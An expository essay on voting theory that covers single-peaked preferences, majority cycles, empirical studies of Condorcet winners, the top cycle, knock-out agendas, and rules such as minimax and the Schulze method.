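In a large group, some people's preferences will almost certainly not fit a shared ordering of the options. A common measure of fit is the largest share of people whose preferences are single-peaked on the same ordering. This share can't be very low when there are few options. Each ranking is single-peaked on 2ᵐ⁻¹ of the m! possible orderings, so even if people ranked the options at random, the best ordering would fit at least two-thirds of them with three options, one-third with four and two-fifteenths with five.

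List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, applied this measure to nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. The table below gives the average shares for each kind of issue, along with the lowest share possible if nobody's ranking has ties.

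| Issue | Options | Lowest possible | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, six Texas polls | 4 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Electricity goals, three Texas polls | 4 or 5 | 0.33 or 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

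The British share is below the minimum because many people ranked some options equally. The average share over all 13 issues rose from 0.51 to 0.61 after a weekend of discussion, so about two in five participants still did not fit the best ordering.

The two New Haven issues came closest to a scale, though none of the issues was a choice between amounts. The airport options were to expand the service, keep it as it was or end it. The tax revenue options ran from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing. In both cases the natural ordering fitted best before and after discussion, and the rankings of about 80 per cent of participants fitted it afterwards. That figure is stronger evidence for the tax question than for the airport, where even random rankings would have given at least 67 per cent.

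Discussion raised the share most on issues that had received little public attention, and hardly changed it on the three prominent ones. The share also rose more among people who knew more at the end, by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.05 among the rest. Agreement on the best option fell slightly on average, so participants didn't simply come to agree.

An experiment in New Haven supports the view that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each group, most or all of the rise on tax revenue came in the period when that group discussed it.

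Elections between candidates fit a single scale less well. Elkind and colleagues describe a 2013 study of Irish election data by Sui and others, in which only 47 to 65 per cent of voters fitted even with two dimensions instead of one. They also cite a 2016 study by Przedmojski that found some data sets close to single-peaked, mostly ones with few options.

### When some voters do not fit

A Condorcet winner may not exist even when a high share of voters have single-peaked preferences. Suppose that, of 101 voters, 50 rank three options low, middle, high; 50 rank them middle, high, low; and one ranks them high, low, middle. Only the last voter's preferences are not single-peaked. But low beats middle by 51 to 50, middle beats high by 100 to 1, and high beats low by 51 to 50.

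A Condorcet winner can still exist when the share is low. List and colleagues report one for all 13 issues, before and after discussion, including some where only about a quarter of the participants fitted a common ordering. In a million simulated groups choosing between three options, they found that a Condorcet winner was more likely when the share was higher.

Bergstrom (2022), in *When are there Condorcet winners despite "extremist" preferences*, explains how Black's theorem can apply to a group even when many voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. Two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out in every pairwise vote, so removing both changes no result. If the preferences left after removing all such pairs are single-peaked, the theorem applies to the whole group.

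Suppose that 101 voters rank three options as follows:

| Ranking | Voters | Opposite ranking | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle, high | 30 | High, middle, low | 25 | 5 for low, middle, high |
| Middle, low, high | 20 | High, low, middle | 6 | 14 for middle, low, high |
| Middle, high, low | 12 | Low, high, middle | 8 | 4 for middle, high, low |

Fourteen voters rank the middle option last, but for each ranking they hold, more voters hold the opposite one. After voters with opposite rankings cancel out, the 23 who are left all have single-peaked preferences, and their median peak is the middle option. In the full group, the middle option beats low by 57 to 44 and high by 62 to 39. In the earlier example, nobody held the ranking opposite to the lone voter's, so that vote was not cancelled.

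## How do majority cycles arise, and how common are they?

Voters' preferences may not be single-peaked even when the options lie on a scale. This often happens when some voters have an alternative outside the vote. The standard example in economics is the school budget, where a family that dislikes the public schools can pay for a private school.

### A cycle over a school budget

Suppose three households must choose a low, medium or high budget for the public schools. The Archers have no children and want the lowest tax. The Bakers depend on the public schools and prefer the medium budget, then the high one, then the low one. The Coopers want excellent schooling and will buy it privately unless the budget is high.

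To see how the Coopers rank the budgets, suppose each household pays 4,000, 6,000 or 10,000 a year in tax, depending on the budget, and a private school costs 7,000. The Coopers value a year of private schooling at 18,000, and a year of public schooling at 5,000, 9,000 or 20,000 as the budget rises.

| Budget | Public school, after tax | Private school, after tax and fees | The Coopers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
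| Low | 1,000 | 7,000 | Private |
| Medium | 3,000 | 5,000 | Private |
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | Public |

They like the high budget best and the medium one least, since it makes them pay more tax for schools they would not use. The three rankings and the three possible votes are:

| Household | Best | 2nd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archers | Low | Medium | High |
| Bakers | Medium | High | Low |
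| Coopers | High | Low | Medium |

| Vote | For the first | For the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low against medium | Archers, Coopers | Bakers | Low |
| Medium against high | Archers, Bakers | Coopers | Medium |
| High against low | Bakers, Coopers | Archers | High |

Low beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low. Rearranging the scale would not help, because the middle option must be one that nobody ranks last, and each budget is some household's least favourite.

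In a larger town with only these three types of household, there is a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half the voters. If 10 per cent of households are like the Coopers, a cycle requires the Archers' and Bakers' types to have between 40 and 50 per cent each. The smaller the group that would go private, the more evenly the other two types must split for a cycle to occur.

The cycle also depends on the Bakers' second choice. If they preferred low to high, their ranking would still be single-peaked, but the low budget would beat medium with the votes of the Archers and Coopers, and high with those of the Archers and Bakers. Low would then be the Condorcet winner, even though the Coopers' preferences would still not be single-peaked.

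According to Lasram and Laussel (2017), in *The determination of Public Tuition Fees in a Mixed Education System*, Yoram Barzel raised the problem in 1973, and Stiglitz (1974), in *The demand for education in public and private school systems*, pointed out that every school budget might lose a majority vote to some other budget. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, divided the problem into two cases. If richer households are less willing than poorer ones to pay extra tax for better public schools, there is always a majority-preferred budget, and it is the one the median-income voter prefers. If richer households are more willing, the richest still leave for private schools and vote with the poor for low spending, against the middle. A majority-preferred budget is then possible but not guaranteed.

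Lasram and Laussel study a similar vote, on the fee at a public university that competes with a private one. Non-students and students at the private university both want a high public fee because it keeps their taxes down, while students at the public university want a low one. Many voters' preferences have two peaks, and no ordering of the voters makes their preferences single-crossing. Even so, the model always has a Condorcet winner, apart from exact ties.

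Evidence from California suggests that voters at opposite ends do form coalitions. In 2000, the state voted twice on lowering the two-thirds majority needed to pass local school bonds. A proposal to lower it to 50 per cent failed with 48.7 per cent support, and one to lower it to 55 per cent passed with 53.3 per cent. *Is the Median Voter Decisive?* (Brunner and Ross, 2009) compares how support changed between the two votes in each school district. The pattern fitted best if people expected the decisive voter in future bond votes to have a below-median income, as would happen if some high-income voters sided with the poor against spending.

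Private schools probably explain little of this. Only about 3 per cent of households had children in private schools, so Brunner and Ross used older voters without school-age children to represent low demand for spending. These voters resemble the Archers more than the Coopers. If only 3 per cent of households were like the Coopers, a cycle could arise only if each of the other two types made up between 47 and 50 per cent.

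### Options that differ in more than one way

Cycles can also arise when a vote covers several issues at once. Miller gives an example with two yes-or-no questions and three voters. Suppose the questions are whether a town should build a library and whether it should build a pool.

| Voter | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Library only | Pool only | Neither |
| 2 | Library only | Neither | Both | Pool only |
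| 3 | Pool only | Neither | Both | Library only |

Voters 1 and 2 want the library, and voters 1 and 3 want the pool, so each project has a majority. But voter 2 cares more about stopping the pool than getting the library, and voter 3 cares more about stopping the library than getting the pool. Voters 2 and 3 therefore prefer building neither to building both. The four options form a cycle. Building both beats building only the library, which beats building only the pool, which beats building neither, which beats building both.

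Miller shows that if each voter's view on one issue does not depend on how the other issues are decided, the only possible Condorcet winner is the package that takes the majority's side on every issue. If that package loses to another package, as it does here, there is no Condorcet winner.

The same difficulty arises with amounts. Suppose three council members must set spending on schools and roads, and their ideal budgets are:

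| Member | Schools | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 140 | 100 |
| R | 100 | 140 |

We can plot these budgets as points on a map, with schools on one axis and roads on the other. Suppose each member likes a budget less the further it lies from their ideal, in any direction. The straight lines through each pair of ideals form a triangle, so any budget is off at least one of the lines. Moving the budget straight towards that line brings it closer to both ideals on the line, so two of the three members prefer the new budget. Every budget therefore loses to some other budget.

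If the ideals had been on a single line, the middle one would have won, as in Black's theorem. Charles Plott showed in 1967 how rare such a winner is with two or more dimensions. Unless several voters share an ideal, the winner must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters' ideals must form pairs that lie in exactly opposite directions from it. A slight change in one voter's ideal can break this symmetry.

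### What McKelvey's theorem says

Suppose that voters judge budgets by distance, as the council members do, and that every budget loses to some other budget in a majority vote. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority votes can then lead from any budget to any other, even one far from what anyone wants, with each new budget beating the one before. He extended the result to a much wider range of preferences in 1979.

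The council can get to such a budget in four votes:

| Vote | Current budget (schools, roads) | New budget | For the new budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, 110 | 129, 129 | Q, R |
| 2 | 129, 129 | 129, 72 | P, Q |
| 3 | 129, 72 | 72, 72 | P, R |
| 4 | 72, 72 | 167, 167 | Q, R |

All three members prefer the first budget to the last. Each new budget is on the far side of the line through two members' ideals, but slightly closer to the line than the current budget. Those two members gain a little each time, while the third may lose a lot. Repeating these steps would move the budget as far away as we like.

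The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not whether groups follow these paths or how often they would. For a group to follow one, someone has to find the right proposals, which requires knowing the members' preferences, and members have to keep voting for small gains without considering where the votes are leading. The theorem also assumes that any budget can be proposed. A short list of options may well have a Condorcet winner, even if the full range of possible budgets has none.

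Narrowing the options can again guarantee a Condorcet winner. If the council must spend equal amounts on schools and roads, the options lie on a line again, with P's favourite at 100 each and Q's and R's at 120 each, so 120 each wins. If the council instead sets each amount in a separate vote, the median favourite is 100 in both votes, so 100 each wins. This result is stable while the votes stay separate, but Q and R would both prefer 120 each.

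### Dividing a fixed sum

When a group has to divide a fixed sum and each voter cares only about their own share, no division is safe. Whatever the proposal, a majority can take some of one voter's share and split it among everyone else. Miller gives three ways to divide 10 among three voters:

| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | (4, 4, 2), with the votes of 1 and 2 |
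| (4, 4, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 | (2, 5, 3), with the votes of 2 and 3 |
| (2, 5, 3) | 2 | 5 | 3 | (3, 3, 4), with the votes of 1 and 3 |

Miller also points out that whenever one division beats another, some third division completes a cycle with them. Preferences over the total to be spent may be single-peaked, but preferences over who gets the money are not. Such cycles affect legislatures in particular, because many bills divide public works among districts while everyone pays the cost.

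### How likely is a cycle if voters rank at random?

Counting the possible combinations of rankings gives one estimate of how common cycles are. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle arises only if the three rankings are rotations of one another, like those of the Archers, Bakers and Coopers. There are two such sets of rankings, one for each direction of the cycle, and each can be divided among the voters in six ways. Cycles therefore arise in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent.

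If every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely, these shares become probabilities. Theorists call this model impartial culture. Miller gives the following approximate figures:

| Voters | Options | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.6% |
| 11 | 3 | 8% |
| Very many | 3 | 8.8% |
| Very many | 11 | 50% |
| Very many | 50 | 85% |

*Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 proof that, for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of options grows.

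The chance of a cycle depends on what "random" means. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) treats every possible tally, meaning the number of voters with each ranking, as equally likely. Three voters can produce 56 tallies, of which two are cycles, so the chance is 3.6 per cent instead of 5.6. With three options and very many voters, the same paper puts the chance at 1 in 16. In a third model, voters' ideal points follow a bell curve and each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal point. Song (2021) notes in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* that the chance of a cycle then falls to zero as the number of voters grows.

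Miller describes impartial culture as in effect a worst case. With many voters choosing at random, every vote between two options is almost a tie, so luck decides it. With three options, if the three results were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, a chance of 25 per cent. The actual chance is lower because each voter's own ranking is transitive, which links the results. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that the chance rises to the worst possible level among elections in which all the votes are very nearly tied.

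Even a small pattern in the voters' preferences outweighs this luck. Suppose 10,001 voters rank a low, a medium and a high option. Nine in ten choose a ranking at random, and the rest choose at random from the four single-peaked rankings. The medium option then wins 52.5 per cent of the vote, on average, against each of the others. With this many voters, chance typically moves the result by only half a percentage point, so the probability that the medium option loses to either of the others is less than one in a million.

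A small lean towards a cycle has just as strong an effect. If the remaining tenth choose from the rankings of the Archers, Bakers and Coopers, each option wins an average of 51.7 per cent of the vote against the next in the cycle, and the chance of a cycle is about 99.9 per cent. Impartial culture is therefore not the worst case when preferences lean towards a cycle, as they do when voters are dividing a fixed sum. We need evidence to tell which way real preferences lean.

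### Cycles in ballots and surveys

Evidence of cycles has been scarce because detecting one requires knowing how voters rank at least three options, and ordinary elections record only their first choices. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the research in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and judged that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. Song counts 47 studies in that review, covering only 265 elections between 1955 and 2010.

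Feld and Grofman (1992), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?*, analysed 36 elections held by professional associations, unions and non-profit organisations in England and Ireland. Each had a Condorcet winner, so none had a cycle at the top.

Much larger collections of ranked ballots are now available. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) examined elections in the United States, Scotland and Australia, as well as polls that people set up on a free website.

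| Ranked ballots | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The Scottish elections had seven candidates on average. If very many voters ranked seven options at random, about 37 per cent of elections would have no Condorcet winner.

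The online polls differ so much from the public elections partly because many of them are small. The online polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 ballots for nine options. Small polls often produce ties, and an option that ties with another isn't a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. If ten voters choose between two options at random, the options tie about a quarter of the time. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling website, in which 83 per cent of non-political polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

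Factors other than size also matter. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixed collection of rankings, including sports results. Of its "elections", 86 per cent had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of the rankings of cities did. Another 28 per cent of the city rankings had an option that lost to none but tied with at least one. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to another.

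The two American exceptions were close contests. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had reversed that order, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes. Cycles like these can vanish if a few voters change their minds, so they are weaker evidence of deep conflict than cycles in which every majority is large.

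Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and the study converted these ratings into rankings. They found a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Across all the elections, they found cycles in only five of about 8,100 sets of three options.

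Their explanation is that voters' rankings loosely follow the parties' positions from left to right, so relatively few voters rank a centrist party last. In the Netherlands in 2017, for example, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties.

A cycle was unlikely in that survey, even though two of the three contests had margins of only 8 and 15 among 938 respondents. Reversing both results with 16 extra respondents would require all 16 to hold the same ranking, which only about 5 per cent of the sample held. Most respondents with other rankings would have strengthened one of the existing majorities or changed only one of the results.

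In 83 per cent of the elections, two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe the ratings. With more than one dimension, the theorems of Plott and McKelvey lead us to expect that no position is unbeaten if every possible position is available. But voters were choosing from at most nine parties or candidates, and almost every list had a Condorcet winner.

Song's results from Germany are similar. In 1,022 surveys that asked people to rate politicians, 206 of the 181,579 possible sets of three politicians contained a cycle, or about 1 in 880. This rate cannot be compared directly with the share of elections that have no Condorcet winner, because a set of three can contain a cycle even when the full list has a Condorcet winner. A list of ten politicians contains 120 such sets.

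### Riker, Mackie and the parliamentary record

Scholars of legislatures have disagreed most sharply about how common cycles are. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that cycles are common enough, and voting easy enough to manipulate, that we cannot treat the result of a vote as the will of the people. He supported this with historical cases, including several from the US Congress. Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that cycles are rare and that Riker had misread the preferences of the people involved.

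Both sides have to work from incomplete records, because legislatures seldom vote on every pair. Suppose 101 members choose X over Y and then Z over X, which leaves a cycle if a majority prefers Y to Z. Even if the record shows how each member voted, and everyone voted sincerely, it reveals only some of their preferences:

| First vote | Second vote | Members | What we know | Y or Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
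| X | X | 30 | X is best | Unknown |
| X | Z | 25 | Z, X, Y | Z |
| Y | X | 15 | Y, X, Z | Y |
| Y | Z | 31 | X is worst | Unknown |

Here, 15 members certainly prefer Y and 25 certainly prefer Z, while the other 61 could prefer either. There is a cycle if at least 36 of those 61 prefer Y. A historian has to judge how likely that is from speeches, party positions or other votes, and Riker and Mackie disagree on this judgment. The evidence has the same gap in one of Riker's best-known cases, the Powell amendment to a school-aid bill.

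Evidence from elections does not settle the dispute, because legislatures vote on different kinds of questions. Parties and candidates tend to fit a rough left-right order, while a spending bill may be largely about which districts get the money, and theory predicts cycles in that case. But Miller notes that the few options on an agenda may not include a cycle even if the full set of possible proposals does.

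Asking voters about every pair of options provides the comparisons missing from the record. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a cycle in a Danish opinion poll that asked about every pair of possible prime ministers. Bochsler (2010), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, found another in a referendum in the Swiss canton of Bern on 28 November 2004, which used a multi-option procedure that makes cycles visible. But Bochsler argues that strategic voting may have produced this cycle, so the voters' true preferences may not have been cyclical.

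## What does a knock-out return when preferences cycle?

A knock-out always produces a winner, even when majority preference runs in a circle. With the three school budgets, low beats medium, medium beats high and high beats low, each by two households to one. There are three possible agendas:

| First vote | Survivor | Enters last | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low against medium | Low | High | High |
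| Medium against high | Medium | Low | Low |
| High against low | High | Medium | Medium |

When three budgets form a cycle, the one that enters last always wins. Each budget beats one of the others and loses to the other. The winner of the first vote has already beaten the only budget it can beat, so it loses to the one still waiting. A bracket of three gives the same result, because the budget that skips the preliminary vote is in effect the last to enter.

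### The top cycle

A longer list may contain a cycle alongside options that lose to everything in it. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it forms the top cycle by itself. In Miller's earlier example, x, y and z form a cycle but v beats all three, so the top cycle is v alone. If v lost to all three, the top cycle would be x, y and z.

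At least one set with this property always exists, because the full list of options has nothing outside it to beat. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, explain why only one set can be the smallest. Of any two sets with the property, one must contain the other. Otherwise, an option found only in the first set and an option found only in the second would have to beat each other, which is impossible.

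Without ties, a top cycle has either one member or at least three. If it had only two, one would beat the other and everything outside the set, and would therefore be a Condorcet winner.

A group that has the results of a round robin can find the top cycle quickly. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions* that every option in the cycle has more pairwise wins than any option outside it. The group can therefore start with the option that has the most wins, add every option that beats it, then every option that beats one of those, and stop when no more can be added.

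### Why the winner always comes from the top cycle

A knock-out always returns an option in the top cycle. Such an option can lose only to another member of the cycle, so at least one member remains after every vote. This is true whichever options meet, in both sequential knock-outs and brackets.

In a sequential knock-out, every member of the top cycle can win under some agenda. Horan and Sprumont's *Two-Stage Majoritarian Choice* (2021) credits this result to Miller's *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (1977). The proof arranges all the options in a chain, starting with the chosen member, so that each option beats the next.

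W can reach every other option through some series of wins, in which W beats A, A beats B, and so on. Suppose W could not reach some options. Neither W nor anything it can reach would beat any of them, so each of them would beat W and everything W can reach. These unreachable options would then form a set whose members each beat everything outside it, and the top cycle would have to lie within that set. But W is in the top cycle and not in that set, so W can reach every other option.

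The longest chain that starts with W and repeats no option includes every option. Suppose it left out some option Q. If any option on the chain beat Q, we could insert Q right after the last one that did, because Q would beat the next option, if there were one. This would make the chain longer, so no option on the chain can beat Q. The same holds for every other option left out, so W could not reach Q, which contradicts the previous step.

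The agenda is this chain in reverse. Each option beats the one that entered just before it, and W, which enters last, wins.

### Four options, three voters

Miller gives an example in which the top cycle contains all four options:

| Voter | Best | 2nd | 3rd | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z | v |
| 2 | y | z | v | x |
| 3 | z | v | x | y |

The six pairwise votes come out as follows:

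| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| x | y (2–1) | z (1–2), v (1–2) |
| y | z (2–1), v (2–1) | x (1–2) |
| z | x (2–1), v (3–0) | y (1–2) |
| v | x (2–1) | y (1–2), z (0–3) |

Options y and z have two wins each, and x and v have one each. Miller mistakenly names x and y as the options with the most wins. The cycle runs from x to y to z to v and back to x.

To make v win, we reverse the chain that starts at v, which is v, x, y, z. With the resulting agenda z, y, x, v, option y beats z, x beats y, and v beats x, each by 2 votes to 1. The group adopts v although all three voters prefer z to v. The agenda v, z, y, x elects x, the agenda x, v, z, y elects y, and the agenda y, x, v, z elects z.

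Four options can meet in only three different brackets:

| Semi-finals | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| x against y, z against v | x and z | z |
| x against z, y against v | z and y | y |
| x against v, y against z | v and y | y |

The winner of a four-option bracket has to beat two others, and x and v beat only one each, so neither can win. A bracket also stays inside the top cycle, but it may not be able to return every member.

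### How much late entry helps

Duncan Black wrote that "the later any motion enters the voting, the greater its chance of adoption". *A precise restatement and extension of Black's theorem on voting orders* (Niemi and Gretlein, 1985) turned this remark into a theorem, and *An extension of Black's theorem on voting orders to the successive procedure* (Niemi and Rasch, 1987) showed that it also applies to the successive procedure. The advantage of entering late depends on sincere voting, and it reverses when members look ahead.

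An option that wins a sequential knock-out still wins if it is moved to a later place while the others keep their order. If W wins from its original place, it beats the survivor of the earlier votes and every option that enters afterwards. When W enters later, it meets either that survivor or one of those later options, and it beats them all.

The four-option example shows how large the advantage can be. The order of the first two options makes no difference, so there are 12 distinct agendas. Each option is in the first pair in six of them, third in three and last in three.

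| Option | Wins from first or second place | Wins from third place | Wins from last place | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 12 |
| y | 0 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 12 |
| z | 0 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 12 |
| v | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 12 |

Entering last is neither sufficient nor necessary for winning. With the agenda x, y, z, v, option z beats x and then v, so it wins from third place. An option that enters last wins only if it beats the winner of the earlier votes. Option x beats only y, but it wins whenever it enters last, because y beats both z and v and so always wins the earlier votes.

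When there is no Condorcet winner, neither of the first two members of the top cycle to enter can win. At most one survives their meeting, and to win it would have to beat every later member, which would make it a Condorcet winner.

Options outside the top cycle have no effect on the result. A fourth school budget that loses to the other three can enter at any point without changing the winner. If the agenda is low, medium, high and then the new budget, high still wins because it is the last member of the top cycle to enter. Rearranging the options that enter after the winner also makes no difference, because the winner beats them all.

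When there is no Condorcet winner, a chair who knows the members' preferences can pick any option in the top cycle and build an agenda that elects it.

### What the group loses

When preferences cycle, the agenda of a sequential knock-out favours some options over others. But no method could pick one of the three school budgets and treat all households and all budgets alike. Suppose we rename low as medium, medium as high and high as low. The Archers' ranking becomes the Bakers', the Bakers' becomes the Coopers' and the Coopers' becomes the Archers', so the group still has the same three rankings. A method that treats households alike must therefore pick the same name as before, but to treat budgets alike it must pick the same budget under its new name, and every name has changed. The choice has to depend on something besides the preferences, which in a knock-out is the agenda.

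The result can also go against a unanimous preference, as when v wins although everyone prefers z. Each voter is on the losing side once in those three votes, and each ends up with an option they rank one place below z. This can happen only with at least four options. If every voter prefers z to v, then z beats everything that v beats, because each voter who ranks v above another option also ranks z above it. So v can win a sequential knock-out that includes z only if some option beats z and v beats a different one.

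For the same reason, v cannot win a four-option bracket. It would have to beat two options, and z would beat those two and v, making z the Condorcet winner. With five options, v can win if z loses the preliminary vote.

Brandt and Lederer expect such cases to be rare, since most real elections have a Condorcet winner and large electorates are seldom unanimous about any pair of options. The second reason applies less to small committees, because three members who rank the options at random all agree about any given pair a quarter of the time.

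An option that cannot win may also change which option does. With the agenda v, x, y, z, option v beats x, y beats v, and y beats z, so y wins. If nobody proposes v, then x beats y, z beats x, and z wins. Everyone prefers z to v, but adding v makes z lose, because v knocks out x, which would have knocked out y. Horan and Sprumont use an example with the same pattern of majorities to show that a sequential knock-out may choose z from x, y and z, and choose z over v, but choose y from all four.

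The minutes do not reveal the cycle. With the agenda z, y, x, v, they show y beating z, x beating y and v beating x. A group with the transitive majority ranking v, x, y, z would produce the same results. A reader who assumed transitivity would conclude that a majority prefers v to z, when nobody does.

### Testing the winner

The group can find out that there is no Condorcet winner by checking the knock-out's winner against the options that the winner has not met. When v has won from last place, one extra vote is enough, because v loses to both y and z. If the group then adopts whichever option defeats the winner and tests that one in turn, it may never stop. Here z replaces v, y replaces z, x replaces y, and v replaces x. The group needs a further rule for choosing an option, and it should agree on the rule in advance, since members who know the results can pick a rule for the option it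 elects.

The simplest rule is to keep the status quo when the test fails. But this favors one option, and if v is the status quo, the group keeps v even though everyone prefers z.

Drawing lots for the agenda gives every option the same chance of a good place and needs no extra votes. In the four-option example, y then wins with probability 5/12 and x and z with 3/12 each, but v can still win, with probability 1/12.

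### Rules for using the full results

After a round robin, the group can use all the pairwise results to choose a winner. If voting on every pair would take too long, each member can submit one complete ranking and the group can calculate the pairwise results from those, though ranking 16 options is a lot of work.

Horan and Sprumont propose a rule for groups that have a natural priority among the options, such as lower cost or the order in which members proposed them. The group first drops every option that loses to one with higher priority. Each option left beats every other remaining option with higher priority, so the one with the lowest priority beats the rest and wins. If later options on an agenda get higher priority, this rule sometimes chooses a different option from the sequential knock-out, and when it does, a majority prefers the rule's choice. With the budgets in the order low,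 medium, high, the rule drops low and chooses medium, whereas the knock-out chooses high. But like the knock-out, the rule can return any member of the top cycle, including v.

Other rules take account of the size of each majority. Minimax, for example, chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the cycle in the 2021 Minneapolis council election, Gordon's worst defeat was by 225 votes, Worlobah's by 73 and Arab's by 15, so minimax would choose Arab. A knock-out among the three would choose whoever entered last.

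Minimax cannot elect an option if every voter prefers the same other option to it. That unanimous defeat is the largest possible, and the worst defeat of any voter's first choice is smaller. In the four-option example, minimax rules out v and leaves x, y and z tied, each with a worst defeat of 2 to 1.

But minimax can choose an option that a knock-out never would. Suppose 99 voters divide equally among the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Of these voters, 49 rank a fourth option, w, first and the other 50 rank it last. Options x, y and z each lose once, by 66 to 33, whereas w loses to all three by 50 to 49. Minimax chooses w because its worst defeat is the narrowest, even though w is the only option outside the top cycle.

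The Schulze method avoids this by comparing chains of victories. Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, trace its origin to 1997 and name the Debian software project among its users. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and the strength of one option against another is that of the strongest chain between them. In Minneapolis, the chains would be:

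| From | To | Strongest chain | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Gordon | Direct | 225 |
| Gordon | Arab | Through Worlobah | 15 |
| Arab | Worlobah | Through Gordon | 73 |
| Worlobah | Arab | Direct | 15 |
| Gordon | Worlobah | Direct | 73 |
| Worlobah | Gordon | Through Arab | 15 |

Arab is stronger than both rivals and wins. In the 99-voter example, w beats no other option, so no chain of victories starts from it and it cannot win. The method always chooses from the top cycle. It also respects unanimity. If every voter prefers z to v, a chain from v to z could be equally strong only if every victory in it were unanimous, but then every voter would prefer v to z. In the four-option example, this method also leaves a tie between x, y and z, so the group still needs a way to break ties.

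Every such rule has some cost. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement and resolvability*, proves that no method using ranked ballots can have all four of these properties:

- It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.
- It never elects an option that loses to every other.
- A winner never loses because one more voter turns up who ranks it first.
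- Any option in a tie for first place can become the sole winner if a few more voters turn up, up to some number fixed in advance.

Minimax lacks the second property, as w's victory shows, but has the third. An extra voter who ranks x first reduces x's worst defeat by one vote and cannot reduce any other option's worst defeat by more than one. The Schulze method has the other three properties, so an extra supporter's vote must sometimes make a winner lose.

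Supporters can harm their favourite by turning up to vote in a sequential knock-out as well. Suppose 20 households rank the school budgets like the Archers, 49 like the Bakers and 30 like the Coopers, and the agenda is low, medium, high. Low beats medium by 50 to 49, and high then beats low by 79 to 20. If two more households turn up whose favourite is high, followed by medium and then low, medium beats low by 51 to 50 and then beats high by 69 to 32.

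## How much can the person who sets the agenda control the result?

A chair who wants a particular option to win can order the votes, draw the bracket and choose which options are on the list. If the list includes a Condorcet winner, that option wins a knock-out with sincere voters in any order and any bracket. The order and bracket matter when there is no Condorcet winner or when the group uses a different procedure. Control of the list matters in either case, because a group cannot choose an option that is not on it.

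### Ordering the votes

In a sequential knock-out, a chair who knows the majority preference can elect any option in the top cycle and no others. Finding the right agenda is computationally easy. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, show that with n voters and m options, working out the pairwise results takes on the order of n·m² steps, and arranging the options in a suitable chain takes on the order of m³ more. For 100 voters and 16 options, that is about 30,000 steps.

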